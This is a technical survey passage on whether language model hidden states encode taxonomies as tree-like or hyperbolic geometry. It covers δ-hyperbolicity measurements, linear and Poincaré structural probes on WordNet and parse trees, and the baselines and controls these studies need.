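Random points in a high-dimensional space are nearly equidistant, so they look like a nearly perfect tree when δ is measured relative to the typical distance. If every coordinate comes from a standard Gaussian distribution in D dimensions, the distance between two points is about √(2D), with a standard deviation of about 1. At 2,048 dimensions, that distance is about 64. For four such points, the three sums are almost equal, and the average δ is about 0.42, or 0.7% of the typical distance, compared with 29% for the square.

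Murtagh measured a related effect with triangles. In an ultrametric, the two longest sides of every triangle are equal. He sampled 300 triangles from 100 random Gaussian points and counted those that fit, allowing a difference of 2 degrees between the two relevant angles:

| Dimensions | Triangles that fit | Equilateral triangles |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13% | 1% |
| 200 | 36% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 80% | 77% |
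| 20,000 | 98% | 98% |

Murtagh welcomes this result because simple structure makes large datasets easier to search, but for someone testing for a taxonomy it is a false positive. The false positive can be recognised from the last column. When he generated two real clusters in 20,000 dimensions, 96% of triangles fit, but only 22% of all triangles were equilateral, while 74% had one short side and two long ones. The choice of coordinates can matter as much as the data. For 150 iris flowers with four measurements each, 1.7% of triangles fit. After he recoded the same measurements as 123 yes-or-no columns, 94.8% did.

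In *Hyperbolic Genome Embeddings*, Khan, Chlenski and Pe'er (2025) measured δ for vectors representing DNA sequences, using the scale 2δ/diameter, where the diameter is the largest distance in the set. Points from hyperbolic spaces of 200 to 1,000 dimensions scored up to 0.2 lower than points from the hyperbolic plane, and the drop was larger in flat and spherical spaces. They call this effect "emergent hyperbolicity". To account for it, they compared their vectors with Gaussian points of the same dimension. Of 43 datasets, 25 had significantly lower δ than this baseline, which is much weaker support for tree structure than the raw scores suggest.

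Even this baseline is imperfect for language models, because hidden states usually vary much more in some directions than in others. They therefore behave like points in fewer dimensions and can score worse than Gaussian noise despite having more structure. Random points with the same covariance as the hidden states would be a fairer comparison. Whitening tends to push the distances closer together, which makes a low δ easier to get by chance. Because the score is divided by the diameter, a single outlying vector can also determine the result. For example, adding a fifth point 1,000 units from the unit square reduces the score from 0.293 to under 0.001.

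A researcher who knows the taxonomy can avoid most of these problems by checking which of the three sums is smallest. For flower, tree, bird and fish, it should be the flower–tree distance plus the bird–fish distance. With random distances, the expected sum is smallest about a third of the time, so a much higher rate is evidence for this taxonomy. δ cannot provide such evidence because it stays the same when the concepts are renamed.

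### The Hyperbolicity Atlas

*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) is the largest study of δ in language models. Yang, Hu and colleagues ran 2,748 prompts through ten open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek families. The prompts were mathematics problems, programming tasks, pronoun puzzles and questions that invite false answers. For each prompt and layer, they sampled 2,000 groups of four tokens and estimated δ from the Euclidean distances between hidden states. The ten models have 298 layers in total, counting each model's input embeddings as a layer, so the study contains 818,904 measurements.

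The points are all the tokens in a prompt, including punctuation and words such as *the*, so the study does not test whether the model places *owl* near *bird*. Its main finding is that the score varies with layer depth. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the median score was 0.995 or 0.996 in the middle layers, depending on the type of prompt, and between 0.549 and 0.676 in the final layer. Yang and colleagues interpret this drop as a shift from a very un-tree-like arrangement to a more tree-like one, as the model compresses the prompt towards a prediction.

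These numbers are impossible under the paper's formula, δ divided by the diameter, because four points with Euclidean distances can score at most 0.293, which is the unit square's score. To see why, let p ≥ q be the two distances in the largest sum, S the middle sum, and D the diameter.

Ptolemy's inequality, which holds for any four points in Euclidean space, limits pq to the sum of two products, one from each of the other two pairings. The product of two distances is at most the square of half their sum, and neither of these sums is larger than S. So

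pq ≤ S²/4 + S²/4 = S²/2, and therefore S ≥ √(2pq).

S is also at least p. A detour between the two ends of p through either of the remaining points is at least as long as p. Together, the two detours consist of the four distances in the other two sums, so those sums add up to at least 2p, and the larger of them is at least p.

By definition, δ = (p + q − S)/2. If q is no more than half of p, the bound S ≥ p gives δ ≤ q/2 ≤ p/4. If q is more than half of p, the bound from Ptolemy's inequality gives

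δ ≤ (p + q − √(2pq))/2.

The right-hand side grows with q and is largest when q = p, where it equals (1 − 1/√2)p ≈ 0.293p. Since p cannot exceed D, δ/D is at most 0.293.

Every median in the *Atlas* tables is above this limit. The lowest is 0.310, for the input embeddings of one type of prompt, and the highest in a final layer is 0.694. Some studies double δ before dividing, which would raise the limit to 0.586, but the middle-layer values and many of the final-layer values are above that too. A different measure of distance would not explain the middle-layer values either, because the undoubled score is at most 0.5 for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Four evenly spaced points on a circle reach 0.5 if distance is measured along the circle.

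The published values therefore cannot come from the formula as printed. The paper does not link to any code, and there seems to be no published correction, so the cause is unknown. The differences between layers may reflect something real about the models, but without knowing what the program computed, readers cannot tell whether a lower value means a more tree-like arrangement. The paper also mentions a control with randomly initialised weights, the kind of baseline these measurements need, but reports no results for it.

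### Token embeddings

Menglin Yang, Ram Samarth B B and colleagues had already measured δ for token embeddings, the fixed vectors that a model looks up for its input tokens before the first layer. In *Hyperbolic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2024), they treated each token of an arithmetic problem as a point and computed 2δ/diameter. The averages for three LLaMA models and Gemma 7B ranged from 0.06 to 0.12. For comparison, they list 0 for a tree, 0.62 for a random graph and 0.99 for a sphere. They conclude that the embedding space has a strong tree-like structure.

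Unlike the numbers in the *Atlas*, these scores are possible, but comparing them with a sphere's score makes them look more impressive than they are. A sphere can score 0.99 only if distances are measured along its surface, whereas the embedding scores use straight-line distances and cannot exceed 0.586. The same applies to *Hyperbolic Image Embeddings* (Khrulkov et al., 2019), whose method the group adopted. That paper called image datasets highly hyperbolic because their scores were much closer to 0 than to 1.

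Khan and colleagues object that the comparison uses reference surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the vectors. A rough calculation for 100 random Gaussian vectors with 4,096 coordinates, the size of the embeddings in LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 3 8B, gives a score of about 0.06 if one takes the largest δ. The measured averages for those two models are between 0.06 and 0.10, so much of the apparent tree structure could come from near-equal distances alone. Menglin Yang and colleagues checked their method on random graphs of known hyperbolicity, which they embedded with a small neural network, and the scores of the embeddings rose with those of the graphs. This is evidence that δ responds to tree structure, but a low score can still arise without it.

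The group's earlier workshop paper, *Enhancing LLM Complex Reasoning Capability through Hyperbolic Geometry* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2024), also covers the last hidden layer of the same four models, where scores were higher, from 0.23 to 0.34. LLaMA 3 8B scored between 0.23 and 0.26, while the *Atlas* reports 0.418 for the instruction-tuned version on mathematics problems. The difference in prompts does not easily explain this gap. The workshop paper doubles δ and the *Atlas* formula does not, so the *Atlas* value should be lower.

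## Training a linear probe to recover tree distance and depth

A direct comparison of distances uses every direction in the hidden states, including those unrelated to the taxonomy. A linear probe learns from examples which directions to keep and how much to scale each one, then measures distance using only those directions. A good score may therefore come from the probe's training instead of from the language model.

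### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, developed the method for parse trees. Let x and y be the hidden states of two words, and let B be a matrix with k rows and one column for each coordinate of a hidden state. The predicted distance between the words is ‖B(x − y)‖². Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only B, to minimise

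Σ (1/s²) Σ | d(x, y) − ‖B(x − y)‖² |.

The inner sum runs over all pairs of words in a sentence, the outer sum runs over sentences, and s is the number of words in the sentence. Dividing by s² stops long sentences, which have more pairs, from dominating the loss. The absolute value is needed because without it a larger B would always give a lower loss, though *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's blog post about the method, omits it.

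A second matrix, trained separately, predicts depth from the squared length of a single vector. Its loss is

Σ (1/s) Σ | depth(x) − ‖Bx‖² |.

In the perpendicular-link embedding, squared distance equals tree distance and squared norm equals depth. Suppose each hidden state has 1,024 coordinates and the first six are the link coordinates of the small tree. If B copies those six and drops the rest, both losses are zero. The links do not need their own coordinates, because B can undo any linear mixing that keeps them separable from the other information.

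Moving the origin does not affect the distance probe, but it can make a depth probe fail on a perfect copy of the tree. For example, if the origin is at bird, every matrix maps bird to 0, so the probe predicts a depth of 0 for bird instead of 2.

The number of rows, k, limits the rank of B, the number of independent directions the probe can use. Researchers commonly set k to 64, as in two recent studies of grammar, *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) and *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026). The tree of a 20-word sentence has only 19 links, so 64 directions are more than enough to make them all perpendicular. A taxonomy of thousands of concepts has too many links for this, so it does not fit exactly. With random link vectors in 64 dimensions, the standard deviation of the squared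 distance is √(2/64), or about 18%, of the tree distance. Training can reduce this error, as can a higher rank, but a higher rank also makes memorisation easier. With 1,024 coordinates, a rank-64 probe has 65,536 adjustable numbers and a full-rank probe has over a million.

Researchers usually score a distance probe by the rank correlation between predicted and true distances, or by building a minimum spanning tree from the predictions. This tree connects all the points using the smallest total length, and the score is the share of true links that it contains. If a probe predicts distances of 1.3 for animal–bird, 1.2 for animal–fish and 1.6 for bird–fish, the spanning tree uses the first two and gets both links right, although the true distances are 1, 1 and 2. For a taxonomy, this score requires including the intermediate concepts. Without animal, the spanning tree would connect bird directly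 to fish, which is not a link in the taxonomy.

### High correlations on WordNet

In *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020) applied the method to WordNet. They ran BERT-large, which has 24 layers and 1,024 coordinates per hidden state, on sentences from a collection of English web text. They looked up the nouns and verbs in WordNet, then trained one probe on their depth and another on the distances between nouns and between verbs in the same sentence.

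They tried a second form of the probe. Any matrix B can be written as UDVᵀ, where Vᵀ rotates the hidden state, D scales each coordinate, and U rotates the result. The final rotation does not change lengths, so they dropped it and trained only Vᵀ and D. This probe can make the same predictions as the ordinary one, but its scaling factors also show which directions it uses.

| Probe | WordNet depth | WordNet distance | Random-tree depth | Random-tree distance |
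|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear | 0.892 | 0.816 | 0.206 | 0.242 |
| Rotation and scaling | 0.882 | 0.803 | 0.136 | 0.220 |
| Scaling only | 0.572 | 0.560 | 0.008 | 0.149 |

The numbers are rank correlations at the best layer. The WordNet correlations were measured on test sentences, while the random-tree correlations were measured on training sentences because a random tree has no pattern that could generalise. Scaling alone does poorly, which shows that the relevant directions are not aligned with BERT's coordinates.

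Depth needed only 19 of the 1,024 directions, while distance needed 263. (Cao and colleagues describe both as needing about twenty, which is true only of depth.) This gap is unsurprising because depth is a single number. In the small tree, it is the sum of the six coordinates, which one direction can represent. When Limisiewicz and Mareček trained probes for several tasks with one shared rotation, 18 of the 20 directions for WordNet depth at layer 16 were also among the 131 for WordNet distance. None of them was among the directions for grammar. So the WordNet information these probes read seems to lie in different directions of BERT's representations from the parse tree.

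Much of the 0.89 depth score, though, could come simply from telling nouns from verbs. Verbs in WordNet are typically only a few links below the top of their hierarchy, while nouns tend to be much deeper, and the paper gives one depth score for both. Suppose a long sentence has equal numbers of nouns and verbs, every noun is deeper than every verb, and no two words have the same depth. A probe that gives all the nouns one value and all the verbs another then has a rank correlation of about 0.87, or about 0.75 if its values also vary at random within each group. Real sentences are less tidy, so these figures are only a rough guide. A separate depth score for nouns would settle the question. The distance score is less exposed to this problem because the probe never compares a noun with a verb.

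Repeated words affect both scores. The training and test sets contain different sentences, but Limisiewicz and Mareček don't describe any step to prevent words from appearing in both. A common noun such as *dog* can therefore appear in both sets, which is the lexical leakage described earlier.

### A failed linear probe and a nonlinear classifier

By contrast, Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto (2021) report in *Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models* that linear probes such as Hewitt and Manning's did not recover the structure of WordNet. They infer that language models encode meaning in nonlinear subspaces. They describe the test in one sentence and don't give scores, the probe's rank or the layer they probed.

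Instead, they trained a small neural network to decide whether one concept is an ancestor of another. They took words from WordNet's definitions, where people had labeled each word's sense, and divided the synsets 70/15/15 into training, validation and test sets with no shared concepts or dictionary forms. For each ancestor pair, they added a third concept from an unrelated part of WordNet. For example, bird, animal and idea form six ordered pairs. Only "a bird is an animal" is correct, so the reverse, "an animal is a bird", counts as wrong.

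They tested 16 versions of nine models and measured F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true pairs found. Scores ranged from 0.77 for Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, to 0.84 for the smaller version of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. BERT-large scored 0.82.

These scores do not show that the models distinguish anything finer than broad categories. Suppose the third concept always comes from a different top-level category, and a classifier uses only those categories. It labels any two concepts in the same category as a true pair, so it gets five of the six pairs right and misclassifies only the true pair in reverse order. Its F1 score is 0.67 if every pair counts equally, and 0.91 if the true pair counts as much as the five false pairs together, as it did in training. The published scores lie between these two values.

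Aspillaga and colleagues also used the classifier's answers to build a tree of 46 unseen concepts. Turning it into the correct tree took an average of 49 edits for BERT and 59 for Word2Vec. If every insertion, deletion and renaming counts as one edit, a tree of the right shape with all 46 names wrong would need at most 46 edits. They judged by inspection that the models captured the main categories but missed the finer relations.

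### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies included BERT-large, so the choice of model cannot be the whole explanation. Limisiewicz and Mareček probed one layer at a time and got their best distance score at layer 6, whereas Aspillaga and colleagues' main classifier used all layers joined together, which gave it 25,600 numbers per word. If their linear test used the same input, a rank-64 probe would have had about 1.6 million parameters and could easily have overfitted.

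The difference in how they split the data is a more likely cause. Limisiewicz and Mareček's test set could include words that the probe had already seen in training at the same WordNet depth, while Aspillaga and colleagues' could not. Ravichander and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, shows that such leakage can have a large effect.

The two studies also measured different things. Rank correlation can be high when a probe captures only broad groups, but recovering the structure of WordNet requires finding the right parents. Distance alone cannot even solve the pair task, because it is symmetric. In principle, a distance probe and a depth probe could solve it together, since concept b is an ancestor of concept a exactly when

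d(a, b) = depth(a) − depth(b).

Bird and animal have a tree distance of 1 and differ in depth by 1. Bird and fish have a tree distance of 2 but are at the same depth. With real probes, moderate errors in either the distance or the depth difference would make these two cases harder to tell apart.

It is also unclear whether the correlations hold across sentences, because Limisiewicz and Mareček tested only pairs of words from the same sentence. Cao and colleagues write that the result holds only for such pairs, but the study did not show that it fails for others. For their own pairs, which come from different sentences, Cao and colleagues favour a bilinear score, xᵀWy, where W is a trained matrix. Unlike a distance, this score can change when the two words swap places, so it can represent the direction of the is-a relation. They found that words in one-way relations such as hypernymy occupy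 fairly distinct regions, but that the vectors encode the logical properties of these relations only moderately well.

Their result makes it likely that simple probes can recover some information about hypernymy, but it does not show that tree distances are linear. The missing experiment is to train Limisiewicz and Mareček's probe on BERT-large using Aspillaga and colleagues' split, and report both the correlation and the recovered tree.

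### H-Probes and trees in the prompt

In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) avoided word meaning by prompting the model with binary trees of three or seven nodes, labelled with random numbers. They asked it for the shortest path from one node to another, sometimes through a specified third node. Because the labels change from tree to tree, a probe cannot memorise that node 5 is always near the root.

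They tested three reasoning models (versions of Qwen trained to work through a problem before answering) and three older Qwen chat models. The largest reasoning model, with 14 billion parameters, got 88.5% of the 1,000 paths exactly right, while no chat model exceeded 18%. They took the hidden states of the nodes in the model's answer, reduced them to their ten main directions of variation, and trained a distance probe with up to five dimensions on half the examples. Unlike Hewitt and Manning, they used unsquared distance. Their depth probe was a single direction.

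The distance probe's mean squared error on the other half of the examples was 0.40 for the largest reasoning model, a typical error of about 0.6 links. The error was larger for smaller reasoning models, and the probe did better on paths that the model had got right. The distance probe still worked well on trees of depth 3 and 4, where the depth probe's correlation was only about 0.2 to 0.3. Dawes and colleagues suggest that models represent relative distance more robustly than depth, which requires a fixed reference to the root.

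But the probe may be recovering the positions of nodes in the model's answer rather than in the tree. All the hidden states come from nodes on the path that the model writes out, and on a shortest path, the tree distance between two nodes equals the number of steps between them in the answer. In the path flower, plant, organism, animal, for example, flower and animal are three steps apart both in the list and in the tree. In half of the examples, the correct answer is a single shortest path, so a probe that used only list positions would get every distance in them right whenever the model answers correctly.

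This would also explain why the probe does worse on wrong answers and why it carries over to larger trees. Linear probes can easily read word position in at least one other model, BERT, from which Limisiewicz and Mareček recovered it with a correlation of 0.98. The comparison in *H-Probes*, which shuffles the nodes of the tree, does not rule out this explanation, because shuffling also breaks the match between list position and tree distance. It would be more informative to test pairs of nodes that are equally far apart in the list but at different distances in the tree. Such pairs occur when the second part of a path doubles back on the first.

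Dawes and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the directions that the probes found. They removed six directions, five from the distance probe and one from the depth probe, from the hidden states at layer 31 of the largest reasoning model, and generated the answers again. Accuracy fell about as much as when they removed the six main directions of variation across the model's reasoning text. It fell further when they removed the six main directions of variation in the node vectors. The probes' directions lie within the ten that contain about 90% of the variation in the node vectors, so removing them takes away a lot of information, whether or not it relates to the tree. The experiment shows that the model's accuracy depends on something in these directions, which may or may not be the tree.

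### Weaker results on mathematics

For a less artificial test, Dawes and colleagues used 400 worked solutions per model to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. Another language model judged which earlier steps each step depended on. The resulting graphs were generally not trees, because a step can depend on several earlier ones.

| Model (14 billion parameters) | Distance, best r | Depth, best r | Accuracy lost: distance directions | Accuracy lost: random directions |
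|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.29 | 0.49 | 5.5 points | 2.7 points |
| Chat | 0.26 | 0.52 | 33.8 points | 6.2 points |

Here r is the Pearson correlation between predicted and true values, and r² is the share of variation that a linear fit explains. For the reasoning model, r² is about 8% for distance, which is clearly weak, and about 24% for depth. The depth result (r = 0.49) is not obviously worse than on the artificial trees, where the same model's best r was 0.37, although the 0.37 includes incorrect answers and the 0.49 does not.

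Position is again a confound, because each step depends on earlier ones and depth therefore tends to increase through the solution. A probe that recovered only a step's position would still score above zero. Dawes and colleagues note that the chat model's solutions are shorter and follow a simpler order, which makes depth easier to recover.

Dawes and colleagues also tried two types of question about trees from HiBench, a benchmark of hierarchical tasks. Probe scores were r = 0.91 for depth and r = 0.37 for distance. On questions about common ancestors, removing the probe's directions left 17 of 33 originally correct answers correct, compared with 24 after removing random directions. But removing the probe's directions also corrected enough wrong answers that overall accuracy did not change. All the probe scores in *H-Probes* are somewhat optimistic because the best layer was chosen using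 the test data.

### What a probe can score without a taxonomy

Controls show how much of a probe's score could come from something other than the structure it is meant to recover. One control trains the same probe on a false tree. Limisiewicz and Mareček used random trees and got correlations of only 0.21 and 0.24, even on the training data, which shows that their probe cannot fit arbitrary trees. They suggest that the score is higher for distance than for depth because the probe learns general properties of trees, such as that two different neighbours of a node are two links apart.

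This control is still too weak if each sentence has its own random tree, because the probe can't memorise a word's position as it could in WordNet, where the position is the same in every sentence. A stricter control would shuffle the words in WordNet once and use the same shuffled taxonomy for all sentences. A probe that scored well on test sentences under this control would be memorising each word's position.

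Aspillaga and colleagues replaced the models' vectors with random ones and got about 50% accuracy, which is chance. Random vectors could hardly do better when training and test share no words, so the result mainly confirms that the split doesn't leak information from training to test.

Another control keeps the language model's architecture but gives it random weights. This model has learned nothing about how concepts are related, but it may still give each word a distinctive vector, which is enough for a probe to memorise words that appear in both the training and test data. Limisiewicz and Mareček cite a 2018 experiment in which a network with random weights scored unexpectedly high on recognising parts of speech. Neither of the two WordNet studies reports this control.

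Comparing the same model at different stages of training serves a similar purpose. If an identical probe scores higher as the model trains, the probe's own capacity cannot explain the improvement. *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues, 2026) reports that speech and text models successively develop subspaces for the structure of speech sounds, words and syntax. These findings support linear structure in general, but they do not test WordNet distances or settle the disagreement about them.

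Word vectors that ignore the surrounding sentence are a good baseline when probing for grammar but can be a poor one when probing for taxonomies. Hewitt and Manning compared BERT with such vectors, which cannot contain a sentence's parse tree. They can contain a taxonomy, though, because an owl is a bird in any sentence. In Aspillaga and colleagues' test, GloVe, which also gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.79, slightly above the smaller GPT-2 model and not far below the best score of 0.84. Most of the information that classifier uses may therefore be available without a language model that processes whole sentences.

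Varying the probe's rank helps show how much the result depends on its capacity. Limisiewicz and Mareček penalized their probe for using more directions and still got a correlation of 0.84 for depth with 10 directions and 0.74 for distance with 52. In *H-Probes*, raising the number of main directions from 10 to 50 improved the probe's correlation, but removing the directions it found then had much less effect on the model's output. The probe with the highest correlation therefore does not always find the directions the model uses.

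The most important baseline for a taxonomy is the score from its top-level categories alone. For grammar, the equivalent is a chain that links each word to its neighbours, which *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) uses to check that a probe finds more than word order. Take a tree with four top-level categories, four groups in each category and four concepts in each group. The 64 concepts at the bottom form 2,016 pairs:

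| Pair | Number of pairs | Tree distance | Distance from categories alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| same group | 96 | 2 | short |
| same category, different groups | 384 | 4 | short |
| different categories | 1,536 | 6 | long |

In this example, a probe that distinguishes only the four categories has a rank correlation of 0.99 with the tree distances, because about three quarters of the pairs cross categories. The correlation is still 0.73 if its predictions also vary at random among the short distances and among the long ones. Limisiewicz and Mareček's 0.82 for WordNet distance is between these values. WordNet is much less regular than the example, so the two are only roughly comparable, but neither they nor Aspillaga and colleagues report the correlation that the top categories alone would give in their data. Scoring only pairs within the same category would remove this advantage, because a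 probe that distinguishes only the categories could not separate the 96 closest pairs in the example from the other 384.

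## Probing in hyperbolic space

A Poincaré probe applies a linear map to the hidden states, as a linear probe does, but measures distance in the Poincaré ball rather than in Euclidean space. If a language model's concepts have a hyperbolic layout, a Poincaré probe should recover the taxonomy more accurately than a Euclidean one, or equally well with fewer dimensions. Researchers have tried Poincaré probes on grammar, but there seems to be no published test on WordNet.

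### From a hidden state to a point in the ball

The probe first multiplies a hidden state h by a trained matrix P with k rows, which gives a vector v = Ph with k coordinates. This vector can have any length, but points in the ball must have norm below 1. The exponential map keeps the direction of v and compresses its length:

exp₀(v) = tanh(‖v‖) × v / ‖v‖.

The mapping into the ball keeps the direction of v and changes its length to tanh ‖v‖, which rises from 0 towards 1 as ‖v‖ grows. For example, if v is (0.3, 0.4), its length is 0.5 and tanh 0.5 is 0.462, so the point in the ball is (0.277, 0.370). Its Poincaré distance from the centre is 1. In general, this distance is 2‖v‖, and the probe predicts depth from it.

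To predict tree distance, the probe uses the Poincaré distance between two points. If v and w are the projected vectors of two concepts and θ is the angle between them, the distance d satisfies

cosh d = cosh 2‖v‖ cosh 2‖w‖ − sinh 2‖v‖ sinh 2‖w‖ cos θ.

A Euclidean probe also needs only the two lengths and the angle, but it applies a different formula to them. When both vectors are short, the hyperbolic formula gives nearly the flat distance, 2‖v − w‖. For two vectors of length 0.5 that are 120 degrees apart, the distance between the points is 1.79 times each point's distance from the centre. At length 2 the ratio is 1.93. The same ratio is 1.73 in flat space and 2 in a tree, so training can make the probe more or less tree-like by scaling P alone.

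### Parse trees in BERT

Chen, Fu and colleagues introduced the method in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (2021) and compared it with Hewitt and Manning's probe on the same parse trees. Their probe has 64 dimensions and a second matrix, Q, which acts inside the ball. In theory Q adds nothing, because applying it after the exponential map gives exp₀(QPh), but they kept it to make training more stable.

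At layer 7 of the smaller BERT model, the Poincaré probe recovered 83.7% of the links in the parse trees, compared with 79.8% for the Euclidean probe. At layer 16 of BERT-large, the scores were 85.9% and 81.7%. The Poincaré probe's advantage was greatest for long sentences.

A more powerful probe might get such gains by learning grammar from its training data. Chen and colleagues checked this with the input vectors of ELMo, an older language model, because those vectors ignore the surrounding sentence. The Poincaré probe scored 25.8% on them, slightly below the Euclidean probe's 26.8%. By contrast, adding a small recurrent network to a Poincaré probe trained on distance and depth together raised its ELMo score from 19.3% to 74.1%.

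They also classified film reviews by the distances from each word to one "positive" and one "negative" point. At layer 9, accuracy was 84.9% for the Poincaré probe and 81.7% for the Euclidean one. Two opposite poles have little hierarchical structure, so this result has little bearing on taxonomies.

### Curvature or nonlinearity

The exponential map makes the Poincaré probe nonlinear, whereas Hewitt and Manning's is linear. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues therefore tried Euclidean probes with two matrices and a standard nonlinear function between them. The scores are percentages of links recovered:

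| Vectors | Euclidean, linear | Euclidean, nonlinear | Poincaré |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 7 | 79.9 | 84.0–84.5 | 83.7 |
| ELMo input vectors | 26.7 | 29.5–29.8 | 25.8 |
| Random vectors | 18.7 | 21.5–22.2 | 19.9 |

A nonlinear probe in Euclidean space does at least as well on BERT. It also scores higher on vectors without grammatical information, so the margin between BERT and ELMo is smaller, at 54.4 to 54.7 points compared with 57.9 for the Poincaré probe. This modestly favours the Poincaré probe, but the larger margin could come from either the curvature or the particular nonlinear function. A better control would apply the same exponential map and then measure Euclidean distance inside the ball, with one learned scale factor.

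The depth results also suggest that curvature may matter less than training. Chen and colleagues fit depth to the squared distance from the centre, which is 4‖QPh‖². This is Hewitt and Manning's depth formula with B = 2QP, so the two depth probes can make the same predictions if they have equal rank. At layer 7 of BERT, however, the Poincaré probe found the root word in 91.3% of sentences and the Euclidean probe in 88.0%. Curvature cannot explain this 3.3-point gap, which is nearly as large as the 3.9-point gap for distance.

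The lower Euclidean scores must come mainly from the difficulty of finding one linear map that works for all sentences, because with squared distances, 64 dimensions are enough to fit the tree of almost any single sentence. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the lower scores to the difficulty of fitting trees into flat space.

In two dimensions, flat space is too small. When Chen and colleagues trained probes on distance and depth together, the Euclidean probe recovered 24.3% of links and the Poincaré probe 40.5%. Even here the role of curvature is unclear, because a curvature of only −0.1 gave 38.7%. If squared distance from the centre matches depth, which is the training target, a word at depth 8 lies 2.83 units out. A circle of that radius has three times the circumference of a flat one at curvature −1, but only 14% more at curvature −0.1. That much extra room probably doesn't account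 for most of the improvement.

Squaring the distance causes another problem. A hyperbolic layout resembles a tree when the distance between siblings is nearly twice their distance from their parent. Squaring turns that ratio into nearly 4, while the tree requires 2. Chen and colleagues adopted the squared distance from Hewitt and Manning, so they did not test the layout that makes hyperbolic space attractive for taxonomies. They also say they cannot conclude that BERT's syntactic subspaces are hyperbolic.

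### Hyperbolic probes of newer models

The closest recent work, *Hesitation Has a Geometry* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), trains hyperbolic probes on next-token entropy rather than a taxonomy. This entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. The probes map hidden states of two Qwen2.5-Math models and Llama 3.1 8B into a 128-dimensional Poincaré ball. They use a two-layer neural network instead of a single matrix, and their curvature is learned. On new problems, they put 82% to 90% of pairs of states in the right order.

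They then used the probe to shift hidden states at uncertain tokens, which improved accuracy on mathematics problems by up to 1.8 points. When they repeated the experiment on the smallest model with a Euclidean probe, the gain disappeared. This is some evidence that hyperbolic coordinates are useful for steering a model, but not that the hidden states have a tree structure, because entropy is a single number for each state and can be represented along a line.

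Dawes and colleagues offer a convenient starting point for a more direct test. Their Euclidean probes use at most five dimensions and unsquared distance, the conditions under which flat space distorts trees most. Replacing their distance formula with the Poincaré one would be a small change to public code, but tree distance could still be confused with list position.

### A fair comparison on WordNet

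The Euclidean and hyperbolic probes should use the same hidden states, the same number of dimensions and a single matrix P. The comparison should also include squared and unsquared distance in both geometries, which makes four probes, because squared distance suits perpendicular links and unsquared distance suits the ball.

Learning the curvature gives the hyperbolic probe one extra parameter. This is equivalent to fixing the curvature at −1 and learning how many hyperbolic units correspond to one is-a link. Because the probe becomes Euclidean as the curvature approaches 0, a perfectly trained hyperbolic probe can never fit its training data worse than a Euclidean one, so only held-out data can show an advantage. If the learned curvature is so close to 0 that all the concepts lie in a nearly flat region around the centre, hyperbolic space is unnecessary.

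Numerical precision limits how far from the centre a probe can place concepts. A point at hyperbolic distance r from the centre has norm tanh(r/2), which falls short of 1 by about 2e⁻ʳ. In 32-bit arithmetic, the norm rounds to 1 at about r = 18, which puts the point on the boundary, infinitely far from everything else. In 64-bit arithmetic, the limit is about 38. Some WordNet chains have up to 20 links, so even links of length 1 can exceed the 32-bit limit. Shorter links avoid the problem but give a less tree-like layout. A squared-distance probe needs a radius of only √20 ≈ 4.5 for the same depth, so it could outperform a hyperbolic probe merely because it avoids this rounding error. Some researchers use the Lorentz model, a different coordinate system for hyperbolic space, partly because it is more numerically stable.

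Both probes need to be tested on held-out subtrees, because a matrix P can map any set of linearly independent hidden states to any positions. Gemma 2B's vectors have 2,048 coordinates, so the vectors for the 593 noun synsets in Park and colleagues' data could be linearly independent. If they are, a probe can arrange them into the correct taxonomy or a shuffled one equally well, and a perfect score on the training concepts would not be evidence that Gemma represents the taxonomy.

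The test should also vary the probe's dimension, from two to several hundred. The hyperbolic advantage will probably shrink as the Euclidean probe gets more dimensions, as it did for grammar. With joint training on distance and depth, Chen and colleagues' gap fell from 16.2 points in two dimensions to 4.4 points with a 64-dimensional Poincaré probe. It might fall more slowly for WordNet, which has thousands of links to fit, compared with a few dozen in a sentence. If a hyperbolic advantage remains even when the Euclidean probe has ample dimensions, a shortage of dimensions cannot explain it, and a nonlinear Euclidean probe becomes the more important comparison.

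Whether hyperbolic or Euclidean models perform better can depend on the score. *Hyperbolic Latent Geometry for Tree-Structured Prototype Networks* (2026) reports 150 training runs on features from CLIP, a model of images and text. The hyperbolic models were better at retrieving a category's siblings and cousins, while the Euclidean models had a rank correlation with the whole tree that was 0.108 higher. The correlation result depended on the reference tree and the measure, and the researchers declared no winner on it. For language models, a rank correlation over all pairs could likewise hide an advantage that appears only among closely related concepts.

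### When the probe supplies the tree

The main objection to hyperbolic probes is that hyperbolic space is already suited to trees. The model computes with ordinary vectors, and the researcher adds the curvature by applying the exponential map and the Poincaré distance. A good fit therefore does not necessarily mean that the model's space is hyperbolic.

The objection is right, but it also applies to Euclidean probes. Every probe favours some shapes over others, and Hewitt and Manning's squared distance favours perpendicular links. Researchers can test which formula better predicts distances for unseen concepts, and whether its advantage depends on what the model has learned.

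A calibration experiment could separate the cases. A researcher would build two artificial sets of vectors with 2,048 coordinates, one from perpendicular links and one from a hyperbolic layout of the same taxonomy, then mix the coordinates linearly and add noise. Each probe should fit better than the other on the set that matches it. If the Poincaré probe fits better on both, a better fit on a language model would be weak evidence about the model's layout. The researcher should also run the probes on a shuffled taxonomy and on a model with random weights, where any hyperbolic advantage would have to come from the probe.

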